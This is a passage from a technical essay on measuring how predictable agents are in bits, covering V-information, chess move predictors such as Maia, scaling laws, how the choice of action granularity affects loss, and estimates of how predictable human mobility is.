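Xu and colleagues also define V-information, the amount by which seeing $x$ lowers the V-entropy. In the example, seeing the time of day lowers it by 0.53 bits for a class that can use the time and by nothing for a class that can't. They illustrate the idea with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decode them, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing. Similarly, seeing the seed of the rock-paper-scissors program doesn't help a predictor who can't do the calculation.

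In Shannon's theory, processing a message can't add information to it. Decoding does add V-information, though, because it puts the message in a form the class can use. The same should hold for a chess spectator who sees an engine's evaluation next to each position. The engine calculated that number from the position, so the number adds no Shannon information, but it may still improve the spectator's forecasts a good deal.

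The definition requires that any forecast a rule gives in some situation also be available as a fixed forecast for all situations, so that a predictor can ignore what it sees. This guarantees that extra information never raises the V-entropy. Human forecasters may not meet this condition, because people can't always ignore a misleading hint. More information may therefore raise their loss.

In practice nobody can search a whole class, so a researcher trains one member and measures its loss on fresh data, which estimates an upper bound on the V-entropy. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information measured on a sample approaches the true value as the sample grows, provided that the log-probabilities are bounded. The error is typically proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is larger for a richer class. A richer class never has a higher V-entropy, but its trained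 member can predict worse because it may fit chance patterns in the record.

### A limit on computing time

The phrase "with the time and tools at hand" suggests a class defined by how long its programs may run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build one from every program that can compute the probability of a record, and draw sample records, within $T$ steps. From these they choose the program $P^*$ with the smallest value of

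$$|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and $X$ is the whole record. The expected log-loss of the chosen program is the time-bounded entropy. Its length is what they call epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with that much time can extract.

Time-bounded entropy differs from the V-entropy of the same class because it also counts the length of the program. A program that is 1,000 bits longer and saves 0.01 bits per action gives a lower total only if the record has more than 100,000 actions. The time-bounded entropy is therefore never below the V-entropy of the class, and it may be well above it for short records.

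The most extreme results concern pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial, can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. If a generator stretches 256 random bits into a million, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to efficient programs, the entropy is close to the full length of the output. An agent that picks its moves this way is therefore about as unpredictable as dice to any efficient predictor that lacks the seed.

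Their experiment with cellular automata shows that some deterministic systems are much harder than others for the same predictor to learn. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, which all update at once according to a fixed rule about the cell and its two neighbours. The researchers started rows of 64 cells at random, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row fully determines the final row, so each system's own entropy is zero. The models soon made near-perfect forecasts under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued. An observer who measured the loss only early in training could not have known that more computing would improve the forecasts under rule 54 but not under rule 30.

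Finzi and colleagues expect that time-bounded entropy will usually fall as the time limit rises. The sum of program length and loss is certain not to increase.

The same record may also be harder for a limited predictor to predict in one order than in another. In Shannon's theory, the total entropy of a game's moves and final position is the same whichever comes first. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on chess games written in both orders. With small computing budgets the two orders showed no gap, but with larger ones the time-bounded entropy was higher when the final position came first. Inferring the moves from the final position requires reconstructing the game, which is harder than applying the moves in turn to get the position.

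### Three groups of players, four predictors

Online chess is a good place to see the effect of changing the predictor, because the website Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings. Maia, released in 2020, is a set of nine neural networks that forecast human moves. Each was trained on players in a different narrow rating band, and the bands range from 1100 to 1900. For scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (*Maia-2*, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that also takes both players' ratings as input. They scored it and three of the older networks on the same human moves, excluding openings and moves made in time trouble.

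The table gives perplexities, with the log-loss in bits per move in brackets. "Skilled" players have ratings up to 1600, "advanced" players between 1600 and 2000, and "masters" above 2000.

| Predictor | Skilled | Advanced | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 5.05 (2.34) | 5.56 (2.48) | 6.01 (2.59) |
| Maia 1500 | 4.98 (2.32) | 5.31 (2.41) | 5.50 (2.46) |
| Maia 1900 | 4.44 (2.15) | 4.71 (2.24) | 4.86 (2.28) |
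| Maia-2 | 4.30 (2.10) | 3.90 (1.96) | 4.02 (2.01) |

The masters are the hardest group to predict under all three of the older networks, but the weakest players are the hardest under Maia-2, even though the moves are the same. Someone who used only Maia 1100 would report that people become less predictable as they get better at chess.

The differences between predictors are more informative than the totals. The players' own entropy contributes equally to every loss in a column, so subtracting one loss from another cancels it and leaves the difference in excess loss. Maia 1100's loss exceeds Maia-2's by 0.23 bits for skilled players, 0.51 for advanced players and 0.58 for masters. Without estimating the players' entropy, we can therefore conclude that at least that much of Maia 1100's loss, give or take sampling error, comes from the model's inaccuracy.

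A skill gap may well cause some of the rise in those three numbers, because Maia 1100 learned from 1100-rated players and would fall further behind as the players get stronger. But it is probably not the only cause. Maia 1900's training players were much closer in strength to the stronger groups, yet its loss also exceeds Maia-2's by more for those groups (0.05, 0.27 and 0.27 bits, from weakest to strongest). Maia 1900 also has a lower loss than Maia 1100 on the weakest group, which a skill gap alone would not explain.

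The predictors also differ in their training data, which could matter. Maia-2 learned from 169 million games at the medium-length "rapid" time control, while the older networks learned from a mixture of time controls. Lichess rates each time control separately, and Tang and colleagues point out that a player rated 1800 in rapid is much weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz. The older networks' rating bands therefore mix players of different strengths.

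Tang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the design from that of the data by training a second copy of Maia-2 on the data that had been available to the older networks. Averaged over the three groups, the top guess was correct 51.4% of the time for Maia 1500, 52.7% for the restricted copy, and 53.3% for the full Maia-2. Tang and colleagues attribute 73% of the improvement to the design and 27% to the extra data. This loosely resembles dividing the excess loss into what the class can't express and what the predictor didn't learn. The resemblance is loose because the comparison uses accuracy rather than loss, and because the new design can also learn from games between players of unequal strength, which the older networks had to ignore.

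Accuracy and perplexity rank the groups differently. Maia 1900 was most accurate on masters, at 53.2%, and least accurate on skilled players, at 48.5%, yet its perplexity was highest for masters and lowest for skilled players. The two comparisons use different collections of positions, so the reversal could come from the measure or the positions.

Strong chess engines are poor predictors of people, because people often miss the best move. Stockfish, one of the world's strongest engines, matched 40.4% of human moves at the deepest of the three search settings Tang and colleagues tried. It matched masters most often, at 44.6%, compared with 36.9% for skilled players.

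Information about who is playing also changes a forecast. In one puzzle with a checkmate in one move, Maia-2 gives the winning move a probability of 0.22 when the player's rating is set to 1100 and 0.45 when it is set to 1900. The move's surprisal is therefore 2.18 bits at the lower rating and 1.15 bits at the higher one.

The paper's introduction mislabels perplexities as bits when it describes the improvement from Maia 1900 to Maia-2 as a fall in average perplexity from 4.67 "bits" to 4.07 "bits". In bits, the average falls from 2.22 to 2.03, so the gain is 0.20 bits per move, a third of the 0.60 bits the mislabeled figures imply.

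### Predictors that see only four moves

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) uses much weaker predictors. They are 5-gram models, which predict each move from the previous four, using counts of how often such sequences occurred in past games. The models do not track the board or encode the rules, so they assign some probability to illegal moves.

The researchers sorted Lichess games into seven groups by the average rating of the two players, from below 1000 to above 2250. They trained one model on each group, using between half a million and three million games, and then scored every model on 1,000 new games from each group, which gave a seven-by-seven grid of perplexities. They report that the models generally did best on games from their own group.

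They then used surprisal to guess the players' group from the moves. For each game, they added up the surprisal under each of the seven models and picked the group whose model had the lowest total. They guessed correctly 31.7% of the time from the first 16 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), compared with 14.3% for random guessing, but only 26.8% of the time from the first 100 half-moves.

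That drop is odd, because if each group's own model had the lowest expected loss on that group's games, adding more moves should make the choice more reliable. It did for the four groups between 1000 and 2000, but the success rate fell from 43.3% to 15.3% for the strongest group and from 37.2% to 22.3% for the weakest. Past the opening, one of the other six models often predicted the strongest players better than the model trained only on their games.

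Zhong and colleagues suggest that beginners move erratically and that experts use sophisticated strategies the models can't capture. A simpler cause may also contribute. Openings repeat, so four moves of history often match something in the training games, but in the middle of a game they seldom do. There, the models fall back on very general statistics, and the model with the most training games may predict best no matter who is playing. Either way, the grid reflects the limits of 5-gram models as well as the differences between players.

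The most confident of several predictors is often just the most overconfident. In the same study, the benchmark method consulted all seven models at each move and used the prediction with the highest probability. Using only the model selected for the game was more accurate, by up to 6.6% for a single guess and up to 39.1% when the predictor could name three moves.

### Newer predictors and the weakest players

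Maia-3 is the most accurate of these predictors of human chess moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 884,049 positions from "blitz" (fast) games and found that its top guess matched the player's move 57.1% of the time. The previous best was 55.9%, from Allie, a model that has more than four times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) and searches ahead. On the same positions, Maia-2 scored 52.0% and the older Maia networks scored 51.6%, even with the network closest to each player's rating.

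Unlike Maia-2, Maia-3 takes the seven previous positions as input along with the current one. In a small version of the network, removing that history lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 54.0%, and extending it to 31 positions made no difference. Recent moves reveal some of a player's plans and habits, which can help predict the next move even though the current position (with a few details such as castling rights) determines which moves are legal and good.

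The history helped most with weak players, and a larger network helped most with strong ones. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so even small networks soon reach a limit, while strong players' moves are more consistent but take more chess understanding to predict. In the terms used here, weak players' own entropy would be high, and a weak predictor would have a high excess loss on strong players.

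This would explain why the masters were the hardest group for the older Maia networks but not for Maia-2. It is still an interpretation, because nobody resampled the players to measure their entropy. Networks of different sizes could also share a limit because they have a common weakness or all lack some information. Some of what looked like inconsistency in weak players turned out to be predictable from their earlier moves, which supports this caution. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the best possible accuracy keeps rising with the players' ratings or falls again above 2600, as Maia-3's accuracy does.

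The smallest version of Maia-3 in the main comparison has a reported loss of 1.387. No unit is stated, but if the loss is in nats, as is usual, it equals 2.00 bits per move, or a perplexity of 4.0. This is close to Maia-2's average of 2.03 bits, but the two figures come from different positions and time controls, so they don't show that the networks are equally good.

Most papers on human chess moves compare predictors by accuracy, but the most accurate predictor may not have the lowest log-loss. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) also reports its predictor's expected accuracy, which is the average probability it gave to the move played. This measure omits the logarithm used in log-loss, and it rewards exaggerated forecasts. If an agent turns left 60% of the time, a correct 60/40 forecast has an expected accuracy of 52%, while a forecast of 100% for left has an expected accuracy of 60% and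 an infinite log-loss. Siu and Istead found that further training on extra information improved expected accuracy but slightly reduced the accuracy of the top guess, so these two measures can also rank predictors differently.

All of these results concern human moves. Yudkowsky's argument is about a superhuman engine under a predictor that models only human play. Measuring that case would be easy in principle. An experimenter would give a network such as Maia-3 each position from Stockfish's games and record the surprisal of Stockfish's move. Tang and colleagues use engines only as predictors of people. Monroe and colleagues report losses between 0.330 and 0.363 on engine moves, but for networks trained on engine games. The targets for those losses also describe how the engine distributed its search among the possible moves, so the figures can't be compared with the 1.387 for human moves.

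### What more computing buys

If a predictor is still improving as it gets larger, its current loss is a poor guide to how predictable the agent could be. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) measured this improvement for agents that are programs in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*. For eight Atari games, they trained a neural network to play well and recorded about a billion of its actions. For NetHack, a dungeon game with much chance and hidden information, they used about 55 billion samples from AutoAscend, a program that plays by hand-written rules. They then trained networks of many sizes to predict these players' next actions by minimizing the average log-loss.

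For each computing budget there was a best network size. A network that was too small couldn't represent the player's policy well, and one that was too large used up the budget before it had seen enough examples. With the best size at each budget, the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

$$L(C)=a\,C^{\gamma}+b,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and the exponent $\gamma$ is negative. The budgets ranged from about $10^{14}$ to $5\times10^{18}$ operations.

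The most relevant term is the constant $b$, which estimates the loss that would remain after unlimited training and growth of that type of network. This is the V-entropy of the whole family, so $b$ is an estimated upper bound on the agent's own entropy, given the network's inputs. The estimate is an extrapolation. In some games the researchers saw no levelling off in the loss within their budgets and set $b$ to zero, which shows only that they could not yet detect the floor.

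For NetHack, the best number of parameters grew as $C^{0.61}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing used for training. With ten times the computing, the best network is about 4.1 times as large and is trained on about 2.5 times as many examples. When the researchers chose networks by their scores in the game instead of by how well they predicted, the exponents were 0.51 and 0.49. This difference may not be real, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and a second method of fitting gave almost the same exponents for prediction and for play.

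In every game, networks with a lower loss in predicting the expert also scored higher, and the relationship was smooth. This is a graded version of the point about Deep Blue. The best networks reached the expert's score in almost all of the Atari games. In NetHack they remained below it, and they still had room to improve as predictors.

The design of the network matters as well as the budget. Monroe and colleagues compared ways of encoding how the squares of a chessboard relate to one another. With the method designed for chess, a network of 3.0 million parameters had a loss of 1.419, about the same as the 1.418 and 1.420 of networks with 4.6 million parameters and more general methods. It also used about 40% fewer operations per position. The comparison covers only one loss level, so it doesn't show whether the chess-specific method also makes the loss fall faster as budgets grow. Testing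 that would take the same comparison at many network sizes.

### Predicting an agent from its beliefs

None of these predictors represents what the agent believes, whereas a person predicting someone else's behavior usually considers that person's beliefs. Someone who knows that a friend expects rain can predict from that one fact that the friend will carry an umbrella, cancel a picnic and refuse to bet on sunshine. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a language model's behavior can also be predicted from its beliefs.

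Nine models answered questions about 500 cases in each of three areas. The unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. Each model answered 16 separate questions per case. Three were about how likely the unknown was, and the other 13 were yes-or-no decisions that depended on it, such as whether to test the patient. Some decisions came with a probability threshold, a bet at stated odds, or stated costs for each kind of mistake.

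The predictor assumes that one number between 0 and 1, the belief $z$, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the probability of a yes is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case, and the researchers estimated them from training cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from some of the answers and used it to forecast the rest.

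The slope $\beta_j$ determines how predictable the decisions are. Suppose a model's other answers imply a belief of 30%, and its threshold for recommending a test is 20%. With a slope of 2, the predictor assigns a 75% probability to a yes, and the expected surprisal, if the forecast is right, is 0.82 bits. With a slope of 5, the probability is 94% and the expected surprisal is 0.34 bits. Smolin and Wilder found that the more capable models behaved more like the steep case, switching fairly sharply from no to yes at some level of belief.

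The forecasts were good for highly capable models. The concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictor puts in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where chance would give 0.5. The forecasts accounted for 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Both figures were much lower for weak models. Richer model classes, which represented a belief with two numbers or replaced the fixed formula with more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the forecasts, so the simplicity of the original class was apparently not what limited their accuracy.

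These results can't be converted into bits, because the concordance index depends only on the order of the forecasts. A predictor that put the probability of yes at 51% whenever the answer was yes and at 49% whenever it was no would have a perfect concordance of 1 but a log-loss of 0.97 bits, hardly better than the 1 bit of a coin toss. Since the method produces probabilities, one could also compute a log-loss from the same data.

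For the best models, a model's stated probability for the unknown alone gave the predictor over 90% of the forecasting performance (measured as concordance above chance) that all of the model's other answers gave together. Forecasts also generally improved when the evidence about the model's belief came from the same reasoning as its decision. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

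The more capable agents were more predictable here, which seems to contradict the idea that smarter agents are harder to predict. But the predictor had a large advantage, because the agent's other answers already showed whether it thought a patient was ill or who it thought the werewolf was. The predictor only had to predict how the agent would turn that belief into a decision, and every decision depended on a single yes-or-no fact. A chess engine's evaluation of a position is also a kind of belief, but a spectator can't predict which of thirty moves comes next from one number about who is winning.

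## Deciding what counts as one action

Forecasting an agent's actions requires a list of the possible ones. In chess, the rules define this list. But when a software agent deletes a file, an observer could count the deletion, the command it types, or each of the several tokens it produces as an action. This choice of granularity can change the loss per action severalfold, even when the agent and the predictor stay the same.

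### One command or five tokens

By the chain rule, the surprisals of a game's moves add up to the surprisal of the game. The surprisals of an action's tokens add up to the surprisal of the action in the same way. Suppose an agent types a command of five tokens. The predictor forecasts each token after seeing the ones before it, and gives the five that appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1/4 and 1. Their surprisals are 1, 1, 0, 2 and 0 bits, for a total of 4 bits. The probabilities multiply to 1/16, so the surprisal of the whole command is also 4 bits. But the loss per action is 4 bits if the whole command counts as one action, and 0.8 bits if each token does. The perplexity is 16 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

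A lossless change of encoding, which allows the original record to be recovered exactly, doesn't change the total surprisal as long as the predictor's forecast is converted to the new encoding too. A predictor trained on tokens and one trained on whole commands are different predictors, so their totals may well differ. The agent's own entropy and the excess loss also follow the chain rule, so their totals don't change either.

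A wordy agent can lower its average loss per token without becoming easier to predict. If a five-token command has a loss of 4 bits, and the agent puts ten polite tokens before it that add almost no loss, the total stays at about 4 bits but the average falls from 0.8 to 0.27 bits per token. Two language models that split text into tokens differently will also give different averages for the same text. Reporting the total loss along with the number of actions is safer. Readers can then divide the total by the unit they need, including the time taken, which gives bits per second.

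Researchers who compare texts of different lengths often divide by the number of tokens anyway. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They interpret it as assuming that a sentence's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length, and concede that it has some empirical success but "little theoretical justification".

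### Two wordings of one command

Different strings of tokens can have the same effect. The commands `rm old.log` and `rm ./old.log` delete the same file. Suppose the predictor gives the first a probability of 40% and the second 10%, and the agent types the second. The surprisal of that string is 3.32 bits. But the two commands together had a probability of 50%, so the surprisal of the deletion is only 1 bit. The other 2.32 bits come from how the agent spelled the command.

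The probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities, so it is at least as large as that of any member. Merging actions therefore can't raise the surprisal of anything the agent does. It can't raise the excess loss either. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that no processing of the actions, such as forgetting which member of a group occurred, can increase the KL divergence between policy and forecast. The chain rule shows why. Forecasting an action amounts to forecasting its group $g$ and then the member within the group, so

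$$D(p\,\|\,q)=D(p_G\,\|\,q_G)+\sum_g p(g)\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid g)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid g)\big),$$

where $p_G$ and $q_G$ are the policy and the forecast over groups. No term is negative, and merging removes the last one.

In the four-move example, merging C and D lowered the cross-entropy from 2.625 bits to 1.875. Of this 0.75-bit drop, 0.69 bits came from the agent's entropy and only 0.06 from excess loss. The predictor assigned C and D equal probability, although the agent plays D twice as often as C. This error was small compared with the predictor's error in making A the most likely move. If the predictor had split the probability between C and D in the agent's proportions, merging them would have left the excess loss unchanged.

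Merging actions can also go too far. A predictor who treats every chess move as the single action "makes a move" has zero loss on every player.

### Grouping by meaning

Commands with identical effects are easy to merge, but ordinary sentences are harder. Farquhar and colleagues developed a method for merging sentences to detect when a language model is making up an answer. A model that makes up answers tends to give a different one each time. Entropy over exact wordings is a poor sign of this, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as three answers.

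Their method draws ten answers to the same question from a language model and records the probability the model gave each one. A second language model then compares pairs of answers in the context of the question, and answers that imply each other are grouped together. The researchers add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups, which they call semantic entropy. This is the model's own entropy with meanings as the actions, computed without an outside predictor. An experimenter with a predictor could group the forecast too, by adding up the predictor's probabilities for all the strings in a group. That takes some work, because a meaning has far more wordings than anyone can list.

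Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was lower for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 79.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the entropy over wordings.

Farquhar and colleagues report errors that show how bad grouping can make consistent answers look unpredictable. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they list, two gave 1 October 1998 and the third gave only 1998. The method put the full date and the year in separate groups because the date implies the year but not the reverse. Counting the answers in each group gives an entropy of 0.92 bits, even though the answers are consistent. Accepting implication in one direction would fix this case but cause a worse problem. Contradictory answers such as "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" could end up in the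 same group because both imply "1998".

Grouping actions too coarsely hides real randomness. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. If the two answers are equally common, the entropy is 1 bit, but merging them because they look alike would give an entropy of zero.

For an agent that acts, the right grouping also depends on the situation, so an experimenter can't draw up the groups once and apply them everywhere. "Delete notes.txt" and "delete everything in this folder" have the same effect if the folder contains only that file, but very different effects if it also contains a thesis.

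The entropy of a long action can come from the order of its parts as well as their content. When Farquhar and colleagues had a model regenerate sentences of a biography, a new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one had described their profession. This variation came from uncertainty about the order of the facts, not about the facts themselves. The researchers dealt with this by splitting the text into single claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and measuring the entropy of the answers. The same problem arises when an agent edits two files in either order with equal probability. The edits may be identical every time, but comparing whole sequences gives an entropy of 1 bit.

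Dividing by length causes a problem when wordings are grouped, because the per-token figures can sum to more than 1. The five-token command had a probability of 1/16, which is a geometric mean of 0.57 per token. Two wordings of a command that both have that figure would sum to 1.15. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group figures so that they sum to 1. That is fine for ranking answers by certainty, but the result is no longer the entropy of the model's answers in bits.

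### Steering angles

Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, don't come as a list at all. An experimenter can cut the range into bins of width $\Delta$. If the predictor's forecast is a probability density $f$, the bin around the angle $x$ has a probability of about $f(x)\Delta$, and its surprisal is

$$-\log_2 q(\text{bin})\approx-\log_2 f(x)-\log_2\Delta.$$

Halving the bin width in one dimension of an action adds about 1 bit to the loss, so halving it for both steering angle and acceleration adds about 2 bits. Suppose a predictor spreads its forecast evenly over a 10-degree range of steering angles and the driver stays within that range. The loss is 3.32 bits with one-degree bins, 4.32 with half-degree bins, and 9.97 with bins of a hundredth of a degree, and it grows without limit as the bins get narrower.

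Reporting $-\log_2 f(x)$ by itself avoids choosing a bin, but the result depends on the units. In the example, the density is 0.1 per degree, which gives 3.32 bits. In radians, the same range is 0.175 wide, so the density is 5.73 per radian and the loss is −2.52 bits, even though the driver is no more predictable.

The term $-\log_2\Delta$ is the same for every predictor, so it cancels in the difference between two predictors' losses on the same bins. It also cancels in the excess loss. As the bins shrink, the agent's entropy grows without limit, but the excess loss normally approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on the units. For continuous actions, the difference between two predictors' losses is therefore much more informative than either loss alone.

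The 1-bit rule assumes that the density is nearly flat within a bin. It fails when an agent keeps returning to the same few points, as people do when they go home at night.

### Is human movement 93% predictable?

The best-documented dispute over granularity concerns where people go. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) used three months of mobile phone records from 45,000 people. It divided time into hours and recorded a person's place as the nearest phone tower, each of which covered about 3 square kilometres. If a typical person had moved at random among the places they visited, the entropy would have been about 6 bits per hour. The paper estimated the actual entropy at about 0.8 bits, taking into account the order of the visits and the time spent at each place. This estimate involved a good deal of extrapolation, because the records gave no location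 for about 70% of a typical user's hours.

They then turned the entropy into an accuracy. Fano's inequality gives the highest rate of correct guesses, $\Pi$, that is compatible with an entropy of $S$ bits and $N$ possible places:

$$S=-\Pi\log_2\Pi-(1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi)+(1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1).$$

With 64 places and 0.8 bits, the solution is 93%, and the estimates for individual users clustered around the same value. This is an upper limit on how often any predictor could be right using a person's past locations, and nobody had achieved that accuracy. A simple rule that guesses each person's most common place for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. The researchers' own university announced the result as *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). The headline omits that locations were recorded by hour and by phone tower, and it generalizes from movement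 to behavior as a whole.

Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, objected that most of the 93% comes from people staying where they are. They used phone location data from 604 participants in a study of students in Copenhagen. At close to the original scales (one hour and 1.7 kilometres), the ceiling was 95.5%, and always guessing "same place as before" was right 88.3% of the time. They conjectured that the ceiling approaches 100% as the time bins shrink or the areas grow, because people then almost never change area from one bin to the next.

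They argued that the hourly forecast mixes two questions, how long a person will stay and where the person will go next. To isolate the second, they reduced each record to a list of the places visited, without durations. The ceiling on accuracy in predicting the next place was 71.1%. A predictor that always guessed the most frequent successor to the current place was right 39.8% of the time. Another group used the same data with quite different settings for what counts as a place and got a ceiling of 68%, so the ceiling seems fairly robust.

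The chain rule shows how the two ceilings can describe the same person. Suppose someone changes place in 12% of hours, about the rate in Copenhagen, and the choice of destination has an entropy of 2 bits. If leaving is equally likely in every hour, whether the person leaves has an entropy of 0.53 bits per hour. The destination adds 2 bits in 12% of hours, or 0.24 bits per hour on average. The total is 0.77 bits per hour, close to the 0.8 that Song and colleagues estimated. Over a day that comes to 18.5 bits, 12.7 for when the person moves and 5.8 for where. The list of places keeps only the 5.8 bits, spread over about three moves, so its entropy per action is higher, at 2 bits. Its total is lower because it leaves out the timing, which makes it a lossy encoding of the hourly record.

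*The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability* (Smolak, Siła-Nowicka and colleagues, 2021) varied the scales more widely, using data from the phones of 500 people in London. On a grid of the city, the median ceiling for the next time bin rose from 87.6% with the finest cells to 99.8% with the coarsest. The ceiling for the next place rose from 36.3% to 79.5%. Longer time bins lowered the ceiling at first, but once they exceeded one to six days, depending on the definition of a place, it climbed to 99.9% because every bin recorded the same most-visited place.

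A next-place record never lists the same place twice in a row, so a person with only two places must alternate between them, and a predictor can tell the next place from the last one. Smolak and colleagues therefore appear to be wrong when they say that this person's next-place predictability is 50% because either place is equally likely.

The steering-wheel arithmetic would overstate how much harder people are to predict on a finer map. In a study by Lin and colleagues, described in the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the map's cells shrank from about 3 square kilometres to about 0.15, which would have added roughly 4.3 bits if people were spread evenly over the map. The ceiling on predictability fell only from about 93% to about 90%, presumably because people spend most of their time in a few fixed places.

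Converting entropy into accuracy, a step that a figure in bits avoids, also makes the result depend on the number of options. Song and colleagues counted every place a person had ever visited as a possible next place. Smith and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, pointed out that nobody can jump across a city between one reading and the next. They counted only places the person had been seen to reach in one step, which lowered the ceiling on accuracy by more than 30% in some settings. The ceiling falls because the same entropy over fewer options requires a more even spread. With an entropy of 0.8 bits, going from 64 possible places to 10 lowers the ceiling from 93% to 90%, even though the person's movements have not changed.

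It does not avoid the question of scale. Osgood, Paul and colleagues (2016), in *A Theoretical Basis for Entropy-Scaling Effects in Human Mobility Patterns*, worked out how the usual entropy estimate, which relies on data compression, changes for someone walking in a straight line at a constant speed. If the walker's position falls in each square cell $2^n$ times before the walker reaches the next one, and the record has $L$ readings, the estimate is

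$$\frac{\ln L}{2^{\,n-2}+1}.$$

With the readings unchanged, widening the cells from four readings each to eight lowers the estimate by a third. A predictor who knew the walker's speed and direction would have almost no loss at any cell width, but the compression method treats the cells as unrelated labels, so it fails to predict each new cell. Osgood and colleagues conclude that entropies are comparable only at identical resolutions. They warn about using phone records to compare urban and rural users, since rural towers cover larger areas. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but the larger rural cells could have hidden one.

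Web browsing has the same problem. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (2020) describes the visits of one group of users at three levels: 2,910,824 individual pages, 48,819 domains or 409 categories. If every page counted as the same place, prediction would be perfect. The study recommends comparing users only at the same level.

### The result of a game as one action

In a chess game, the coarsest action worth forecasting is the result. On the Elo scale, which chess uses for ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 10/11. If there are no draws, an accurate forecast of the result has an expected loss of

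$$-\tfrac{10}{11}\log_2\tfrac{10}{11}-\tfrac{1}{11}\log_2\tfrac{1}{11}\approx0.44\text{ bits}.$$

Suppose the stronger player makes forty moves, and a predictor's loss on them averages 2 bits per move, about what Maia-2 achieved on human moves. The total loss is then 80 bits, and the opponent's moves would add more. A complete record of the game determines who won, so forecasting the result means merging all possible games into two groups. We should therefore expect a much smaller loss for the result than for the moves.

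Yudkowsky's observer, who is sure of the result but not of the moves, is therefore partly describing a difference in granularity. Two equally matched beginners show a similar gap. Their result carries 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can carry, and their forty moves apiece still carry dozens. What does depend on the difference in strength is the loss on the result, which falls from 1 bit between equals to 0.44 at a gap of 400 points and 0.08 at 800. Whether the loss on the moves rises at the same time is a separate question, and the 80 bits can't answer it. (The result does help to set a minimum for the loss on moves, but that takes a further argument about playing strength.)

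Knowing the result also doesn't help much in predicting the moves. If a predictor's forecasts of the moves and the result are consistent with a single probability distribution, learning the winner in advance removes at most 0.44 of the expected 80 bits, on average. The predictor in Arbital's example doesn't meet this condition. Multiplying its forecasts of Deep Blue's moves gives the distribution of games against RandomBlue, which the predictor expects to win. Its expectation of losing to Deep Blue must come from somewhere else, such as the program's record against other players.

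### Ordinary actions in an improbable trajectory

Software agents also look different when an observer scores whole trajectories instead of single actions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied language models before and after training with reinforcement learning, which here rewarded them for completing whole tasks. Given enough turns, the trained agents completed more tasks than the base models, but their single actions were no better on average. In identical situations, a trained agent chose the better action in 46.8% of cases in a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake.

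To explain this, the researchers used the base model as a predictor of the trained agent. The agents worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The base model's mean loss was 12.20 on the trained agent's actions and 10.25 on its own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The researchers also computed a cumulative log-likelihood ratio,

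$$\sum_t\big[\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(r_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{B}}(r_t\mid h_t)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{B}}$ the base policy, $h_t$ the history and $r_t$ the model's full response at turn $t$. This is the base model's loss on the trajectory minus the trained model's loss on the same trajectory. It reached about 228 for the trained agent's trajectories and 26 for the base model's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that each of the trained agent's actions is plausible to the base model, but that the base model would be very unlikely to string them together.

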